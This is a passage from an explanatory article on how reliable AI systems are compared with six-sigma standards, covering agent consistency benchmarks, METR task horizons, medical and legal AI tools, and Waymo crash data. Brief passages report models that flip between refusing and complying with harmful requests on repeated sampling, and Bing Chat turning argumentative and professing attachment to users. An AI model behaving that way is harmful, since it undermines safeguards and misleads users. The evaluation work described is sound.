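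In practice it often doesn't. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the numbers can affect the total. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but to 101 if the two small numbers are added first. Providers process many users' requests together, and the load on the server can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Every later token depends on that one, so the agent may do something quite different.

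Rewording a request can change what an agent does, just as rewording a benchmark question can change a model's answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the imagined example of an AI travel agent that books the right flight when a customer writes "Friday morning" but the wrong one when the customer writes "Friday AM".

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

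Researchers summarise repeated runs with two figures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent's success rate on a task is s and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a 99.97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5) and a 33 percent chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@5 is the relevant figure for a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, but an airline whose agent handles the same request from five customers needs pass^5, because every failure affects a customer.

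A benchmark contains many tasks, and researchers average both figures over them. The result then depends on how success varies between tasks as well as on its average. These three imaginary agents all succeed in 80 percent of runs:

| Success rate on each task | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 99.97% | 33% |
| 100% on half of the tasks, 60% on the other half | 99.5% | 54% |
| 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

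If an agent fails the same tasks on every run, retrying never helps, but a developer can find its failures by running each task once and then pass those tasks to a person. Average accuracy does not distinguish this agent from one that may fail at any task on any run.

### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most thorough experiment of this kind and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. The group used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that had passed an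 earlier check for faulty answer keys.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then varied the conditions by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, making tools fail with 20 percent probability, and changing data formats and tool names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. GPT-4o also checked the run records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

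From all this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: success or failure, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool faults, changes of format, and rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Stated confidence against the success rate (calibration), confidence on successes against confidence on failures (discrimination), and a score that combines both |
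| Safety | The share of tasks without a violation, and the severity of the violations that occur |

The first consistency measure is closest to pass^k. If s is now the share of the five runs that succeed, a task scores

outcome consistency = (2s − 1)²

and the researchers average this over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1. A single odd run out of five lowers the score to 0.36, and a split of three to two lowers it to 0.04. The ICML version corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this measure, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint are unreliable.

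The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little over 24 months of model releases. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, including the newest. Agents tended to take the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

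Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. The group finds this odd because a paraphrase is a milder disturbance than a broken tool. They explain the difference between the benchmarks by noting that τ-bench allows few valid actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading, while on the open web a misreading can send an agent on a different search.

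Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. But an agent can estimate its average success rate well without being able to predict which tasks it will fail, and agents got no better at predicting this on GAIA. They did improve on τ-bench, but from a very low base, and most models' confidence was still almost useless for judging whether a given task had gone right. Newer models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The researchers keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

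Agents may fail much less often than they did two years ago, even though the overall score has risen only slightly. The group designed its measures to exclude accuracy, and one of them covers only running costs. Outcome consistency can fall as an agent improves. An agent that never solves a hard task scores a perfect 1 on it, and if a new version solves the task in three runs out of five, the score drops to 0.04. Some of the variation on GAIA may also come from changes in web content between runs.

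Five runs are too few to detect rare failures. An agent that succeeds five times out of five on a task could still have a failure rate of up to 45 percent on it, at 95 percent confidence. Even if all 825 ordinary GAIA runs had succeeded, they would show only that the error rate on those tasks was below about 0.36 percent. The experiment therefore could not have confirmed that an agent had reached three nines, though it can show that agents are far from it. The group also used a single agent program for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 paper that builds on these measures, adds that the choice of tasks and of judge can change how agents rank.

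### Whether greater accuracy makes consistency irrelevant

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but call it "practically vacuous" as a reason to focus only on accuracy in current models, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, developers can build safeguards around those failures, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks in each run. Rabanser and colleagues also expect the best agents to keep falling short of perfection on benchmarks, because researchers will keep writing harder ones.

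In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, three of its researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, say they think an agent doing unsupervised, high-stakes work needs three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%) before the nature of its failures stops mattering. They don't believe that agents built on language models are on track to get there. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of their own results, which they acknowledge would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

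If that also holds for error rates, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time is about four and a half tenfold reductions away from six sigma. The assumption is plausible and resembles the power-law learning curves of other systems, but the experiment doesn't test it. The objection seems right for an agent at six sigma, since 3.4 failures per million tasks would leave users little inconsistency to notice. The reply is stronger for today's agents, because a developer who cannot prevent failures needs to know where they will occur.

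### Repeated sampling of safety prompts

Models' responses to harmful requests are unstable in the same way. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a benchmark of requests that models should handle safely. The first round followed ordinary benchmark practice, with three samples per prompt at temperature zero. The second took 100 samples at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

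In the first round, about 82 percent of model-prompt combinations produced no failures. With more samples, failures appeared on many prompts that had looked safe, and some models switched between refusing and complying with the same request. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two among models with similar benchmark scores. In a separate trial, the small model Gemma 3N still failed 5.5 percent of the time at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, compared with 7.6 percent at temperature 1.

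Three samples can easily miss an occasional failure. If a model fails on a prompt 5 percent of the time, it has an 86 percent chance of passing all three samples, but only about a 0.6 percent chance of passing all 100 if it is sampled 100 times.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates the failure rate, but this confuses the failure rate with the number of prompts on which a model can fail. The expected share of failed responses is the same in 3 samples as in 100, provided the prompts and settings don't change, though the average from 3 is noisier. Shallow testing does underestimate the number of prompts on which a model can fail, which matters to anyone whose users retry until a refusal turns into an answer.

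### How errors compound over many steps

Long tasks multiply the opportunities for failure. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability p at each step, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing all n steps then follows the same formula as the chance of passing n tests without an error:

success over n steps = (1 − p)ⁿ

An error rate of 1 percent per step gives a success rate of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, over 100 steps.

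| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10 per million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 3.4 per million | 99.997% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

For a 100-step task as a whole to meet six sigma, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.034 per million.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this formula to language models in talks in 2023. He treated each token as a step and p as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Because (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks exponentially as answers get longer, he argued that models that write one token at a time are doomed and that only a major redesign could fix them.

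The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened before, but real tasks vary. If half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry 2 percent per step, the average is still 1 percent, but the success rate over 100 steps is 57 percent instead of 37. Variation between tasks always raises the average success rate above the formula's result, for the same reason that it raises pass^k. Dependence between steps within a task can have the opposite effect, since one mistake may lead to more. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became argumentative and professed emotional attachment to users in long conversations, until Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

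The formula also assumes that nobody corrects an error. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, its success rate becomes (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ. An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps and repairs nine out of ten errors completes 100 steps 90 percent of the time. Success still declines exponentially with length, but more slowly. To complete 100 steps 99.9 percent of the time, the agent would have to repair 999 out of 1,000 errors. Checking every step can make much longer tasks possible. One system has solved a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error by having several model calls vote on each move.

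LeCun's formula is hard to dispute if p is the chance per token of an error from which the model never recovers, but the formula doesn't imply that p is large. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and ends with the right answer 99 percent of the time makes about one fatal error per million tokens, which is already better than six sigma per token. To show that such models are doomed, LeCun would have to show that p cannot fall as fast as tasks get longer.

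### The length of task that agents can complete

The best evidence on that question comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) partly supports LeCun's premise, observing that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. But agents have been improving quickly at this, and METR's technical paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the improvement mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

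METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

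The 50 percent horizon grew quickly during 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in January, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released shortly afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower limit of 16 hours.

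*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. In METR's results, models did much worse on work without a checkable answer. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

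Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent shortens the horizon considerably. Naam's November 2026 commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, which is at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple reading of METR's results in 2025: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the compounding formula with minutes as steps. The 50 percent horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If h is that horizon and t is the length of the task,

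success = 2^(−t/h)

On this reading, the 50 percent horizon should be 3.1 times the 80 percent horizon, which is somewhat lower than the ratio for Mythos Preview. The horizon for 99.9 percent success would be about 1/700 of the 50 percent horizon, or 83 seconds for a model with a 16-hour horizon. The same model's six-sigma horizon would be about a quarter of a second.

Nobody has measured either of those last two figures, and METR doesn't report a horizon even for 99 percent. Its main suite contains only somewhat more than a hundred tasks, so one task with a faulty check could create an apparent error rate of nearly 1 percent. Extrapolating the fitted curve doesn't help, because the answer depends heavily on the curve's slope. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, METR's type of curve gives a 99.9 percent horizon of 58 seconds if the 50 percent horizon is 4 times as long as the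 80 percent horizon, and of less than 2 seconds if it is 8 times as long.

Ord's reading can also support great optimism. Suppose the 50 percent horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. Agents would then reach 99.9 percent reliability on one-hour tasks in about 15 months and six sigma in under four years. But this projection holds only if every failure comes from the length of the task. If an agent misunderstands one instruction in 200 at the outset, its success rate can't exceed 99.5 percent even on very short tasks, however long its horizon becomes.

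### Success on real research work

AI companies' internal figures suggest that many failures have causes other than task length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

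If agents had a constant failure rate per minute, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. Agents succeeded on 46 percent of the shorter tasks, which would imply about 21 percent on tasks twice as long. They succeeded on 35 percent, so length mattered less than a constant failure rate would predict. The kind of work also mattered a good deal. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

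On short tasks, agents did worse than a constant failure rate would predict. Given the 46 percent figure, a constant rate would mean 80 percent success on tasks of about 50 minutes. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allowed for ambiguous instructions and broken tools, and that agents at Google reached it on tasks of about nine minutes.

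Naam compares these lengths with estimates based on METR's horizons and finds the estimates 33 to 41 times too long. Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as much shorter inside a company. A tenfold difference would still leave the estimates three to four times too long, at a success rate of only 80 percent.

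## Medical and legal systems in use

Hospitals and courts often find out later whether an AI system was right. A patient turns out to have the disease or not, and a judge can look up whether a cited case exists. Researchers have used such outcomes to compare how the same kinds of system perform in development and in use. Several did much worse in use, but AI support for reading mammograms still performed well in a trial of more than 100,000 women.

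### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers usually judge sepsis prediction scores by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites for its sepsis model, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues,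 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays.

*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes a sepsis detection model that missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Since sepsis occurred in 7 percent of stays, these figures imply a missed case or a false alarm in about one stay in five.

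The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but this definition was imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics after they suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent predictive ability may have come from the doctors' own suspicions.

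A study like this is an external validation, in which people other than the developer test a model on their own patients. It shows how well the model works at the participating sites, but results at other sites can differ widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several validations. The meta-analysis of three studies found a pooled AUC of 0.65, so 0.63 was fairly typical. But a hospital at the top of the range would have seen the performance that Epic promised.

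In 2022, Epic released a new version that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it through 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. The last column of the table combines their figures for missed cases, false alarms and the frequency of sepsis.

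| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Correct alerts | Visits with a miss or false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | about 18% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | about 14% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | about 7% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | about 5% |

This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right or too low. The new version did better than the old one at every site. It still produces so many false alarms that staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. A threshold that suits one hospital could be badly wrong for another.

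The 60 percent figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the score for them. At Michigan they made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, and counting them as misses lowers the share of cases the model caught to about 42 percent.

The overall error rate is a poor guide to a model's usefulness when a disease is rare. A model that never raised an alert would be useless, yet at MetroHealth it would be wrong on only 1.8 percent of the visits analyzed, compared with about 5 percent for the actual model.

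In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals that used the new version. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so Thailand screens diabetic patients by photographing their eyes. Google developed a system that grades the photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, but included only gradable images.

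In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Conditions in the clinics affected its performance, and it could not grade many of the photographs, which had not been sorted beforehand. Interviews and observation can reveal problems like this that an accuracy score on gradable images would miss, but they don't yield an error rate.

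If a system rejects one photograph in five and is 95 percent accurate on the rest, only 76 percent of patients get a correct result from it. Patients whose photographs are rejected need a new photograph or a visit to a specialist, who may be a long journey away.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study, tested the system in live screening of 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, a rate of 53,000 errors per million patients. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The clinics referred almost a third of the patients to specialists because of eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs.

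### The user as part of the system

The quality of a chatbot's input depends on what the user thinks to mention. A randomised trial from Oxford by Bean and colleagues tested how well members of the public could use language models for medical advice. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised) summarises the results. The 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios, either with one of three models or, in the control group, without one.

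The models did well when they worked on the scenarios by themselves. But people using them were no better than the control group at deciding what kind of care to seek, and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Participants left out information the models needed and struggled to use the suggestions they received.

Even experts don't necessarily do better with an AI system's help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial had only 50 doctors, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the model.

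A rough formula explains how a good model can be of so little help:

chance of a correct conclusion = a × b × c

The chance that a user reaches the right conclusion can be written as a × b × c, where a is the chance that the user gives the model the facts it needs, b is the chance that the model then names the right condition, and c is the chance that the user accepts the suggestion. With invented values of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.6, users reach the right conclusion 40 percent of the time. A perfect model would raise this only to 42 percent. The formula leaves out people who would have got the answer anyway, but it shows why a benchmark, which measures only b, can be a poor guide to how often users reach the right conclusion.

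A developer can still influence the other two factors, for example by training the model to ask about missing symptoms. The Oxford participants were also acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. The trial is good evidence about the models and users it tested, but weaker evidence about what a redesigned system could do.

Using AI can also affect how well doctors work without it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After the doctors had used AI routinely, the share of patients in whom they found such growths without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI use did cause it, doctors at a hospital whose software broke down would find fewer growths than if the hospital had never bought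 it.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Lawyers who ask a general chatbot for precedents may get cases that never existed. Legal publishers offered a remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents in a database and then passes them to a language model with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

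Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three such tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not select those the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. They counted refusals and answers without proper citations as incomplete. The last column is calculated from the others.

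| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate per question, but Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to far fewer questions, and those answers were about twice as likely to be false as Lexis+ AI's.

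Westlaw's figure is the share of answers that contain an error, so it depends partly on answer length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Westlaw's tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31 percent of its complete answers would have contained one. Length would therefore account for a bit under half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

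The tools' errors don't seem to result from researchers writing unusually hard questions to test such claims. About a tenth of the questions contained a false premise, but the tools were most accurate on those and did worse on the questions that most resembled lawyers' everyday work.

The publishers also used a narrower definition in their claims. LexisNexis later explained that it had promised real linked citations, not perfect answers. A tool can meet that standard and still misstate the law. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI relied on a real abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

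Even experts found some answers hard to mark. When another reviewer independently marked 48 of them, the two marks agreed 85 percent of the time. That agreement is high enough to show that these tools were far from free of hallucination, but too low to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent for legal research systems. Those figures come from tests run between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. The figures refute what the companies claimed at the time, but they are a poor estimate of how often current tools hallucinate.

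### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury case in which they had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected such cases since then. His *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) puts the count at more than 2,000 in late October.

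Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. People without a lawyer accounted for 60 percent of the US cases. Of 3,609 individual errors, 53 percent were invented citations, 26 percent misrepresented real cases, and 20 percent were false quotations.

An incident list doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If AI had contributed to 10 million filings, 2,000 bad ones would be 200 per million, about 60 times the six-sigma limit. If it had contributed to a billion, the rate would be 2 per million, within the limit.

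The numerator is also too small. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many invented citations probably go unnoticed, that judges don't always mention the ones they spot, and that most state trial courts' decisions never reach the usual databases. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. If he records one in every hundred bad filings, the true rates are a hundred times higher than those above.

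Trends are almost as hard to interpret. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The models may have improved, lawyers may have started to check their citations, or judges may have grown tired of writing about the problem. The list is useful for proving that such errors happen and showing what form they take.

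Selective attention affects research as well, since a widely used model that fails makes a more interesting paper than one that works as expected. The meta-analysis that pooled results for Epic's sepsis model also examined Epic's model for predicting unplanned hospital readmissions. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.73 for the readmission model, and the pooled AUC from outside studies was 0.70. That small drop has probably attracted much less notice than the sepsis model's failure.

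### AI-supported mammogram reading in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden compared this with a system in which AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

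The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022, then followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds the raw counts. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

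| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Gommers and colleagues tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the system passed fairly narrowly. Because that interval includes a possible increase, the result does not establish ecancer's claim that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent.

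The increase in cancers found at screening has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Some of the difference may be due to chance, some to slow-growing cancers that would have appeared later, and some to cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

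This is still a good result. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the patients explain it, and an external validation of a sepsis model cannot offer that assurance. But the trial measured radiologists and software together, so it does not show the software's own error rate.

MASAI probably benefited from stable equipment, since it used one type of mammography machine and one AI system. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of another commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With one threshold for all machines, the program flagged 90.5 percent of the cancers on Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7 percent on Philips machines. A separate threshold for each type raised the Philips figure to 77.1 percent. The program's developer had trained it mostly on images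 from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

The Philips group had only 35 cancers, so those percentages are imprecise. The comparison with radiologists, who caught 94.3 percent of the same cancers, is also somewhat biased against the program. Blum and colleagues knew of a cancer only if the radiologists had found it or it had appeared within a year, so they could not count any cancers the program found that would have surfaced later.

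A narrow task seems to be necessary for reliability but not sufficient. Predicting sepsis is a narrow task too, yet Epic's first model did it badly. The inputs may matter more. A mammogram records the breast in much the same way whichever doctor orders it, but a health record depends on which tests and drugs the staff order, and this varies between hospitals.

The software's role in MASAI was also limited. It could reduce the number of radiologists who read a mammogram from two to one but not to zero, so a woman with cancer could not be sent home on the basis of a low risk score alone. Human review is an imperfect safeguard, and Sánchez cites experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the Swedish radiologists were experienced, and less experienced ones might rely on the software more.

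### The measured error rates and six sigma

None of these systems comes close to 3.4 errors per million.

| System | What counts as an error | Errors per million | Multiple of six-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research tools, 2024 | Hallucinated answer, per question | 170,000 to 330,000 | 50,000 to 97,000 |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Missed case or false alarm, per hospital stay | about 200,000 | about 60,000 |
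| Epic's second sepsis model | Missed case or false alarm, per visit | 50,000 to 180,000 | 15,000 to 53,000 |
| Google's eye screening in Thailand | Wrong result for sight-threatening disease, per patient | 53,000 | 16,000 |
| Swedish breast screening, with or without AI | Interval cancer or false positive, per woman | about 16,000 | about 4,700 |

Most errors in breast screening are false positives, which cause anxiety and further tests but are much less serious than missed cancers. When screening was supported by AI, interval cancers alone came to 1,550 per million women. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20 to 30 percent of such cancers on the earlier mammogram. On that basis, 310 to 465 per million were avoidable misses, about 100 times the six-sigma limit.

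Professionals working without AI also fall far short of six sigma. Swedish radiologists made about as many errors without the software as with it, and Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5 percent of adult outpatients in the United States each year. For a screening programme, it is more useful to know whether patients do better with an AI tool than without it, which a randomised trial can test, than whether the tool reaches six sigma.

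The MASAI trial was too small to establish six-sigma reliability. Even if there had been no errors among the 53,043 women in its AI-supported group, the upper confidence bound on the error rate would have been about 57 per million, or 17 times the six-sigma limit.

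## Driverless cars on public roads

In the United States, companies that operate driverless cars must report crashes to the federal government. One of them, Waymo, also publishes the distance its cars drive, so anyone can calculate its crashes per mile. No list of AI failures in courts or hospitals includes the data needed to calculate a comparable rate.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with no human driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 4,000 cars in more than ten US cities and makes over 500,000 paid trips a week.

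### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, including crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per mile |
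|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Waymo's percentages imply only three crashes of the kind in the last row, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true rate could be almost three times the observed rate, but it would still be about 85 percent below the human rate.

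If each mile counts as one opportunity for error, human drivers come close to six sigma for injury crashes, and Waymo's rate is about a fifth of the six-sigma limit of 3.4 per million. But Waymo probably misses six sigma if any physical contact counts as a failure. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months under the federal rule, which uses this definition. Judging by its recent pace, the fleet probably drove about 100 million miles in that time, so it had roughly 8 contacts per million miles. Many of these were trivial. In about 41 percent of the vehicle crashes Waymo has reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour.

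Crash figures are also an imperfect count of the software's errors. They include crashes that other drivers caused. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in many of these another driver may have run into the back of the Waymo. But the figures also leave out every error that hurt nobody.

Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of its death rate with the human one. The fleet has nearly covered the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. One death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's figures exclude.

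### Disputes over the human baseline

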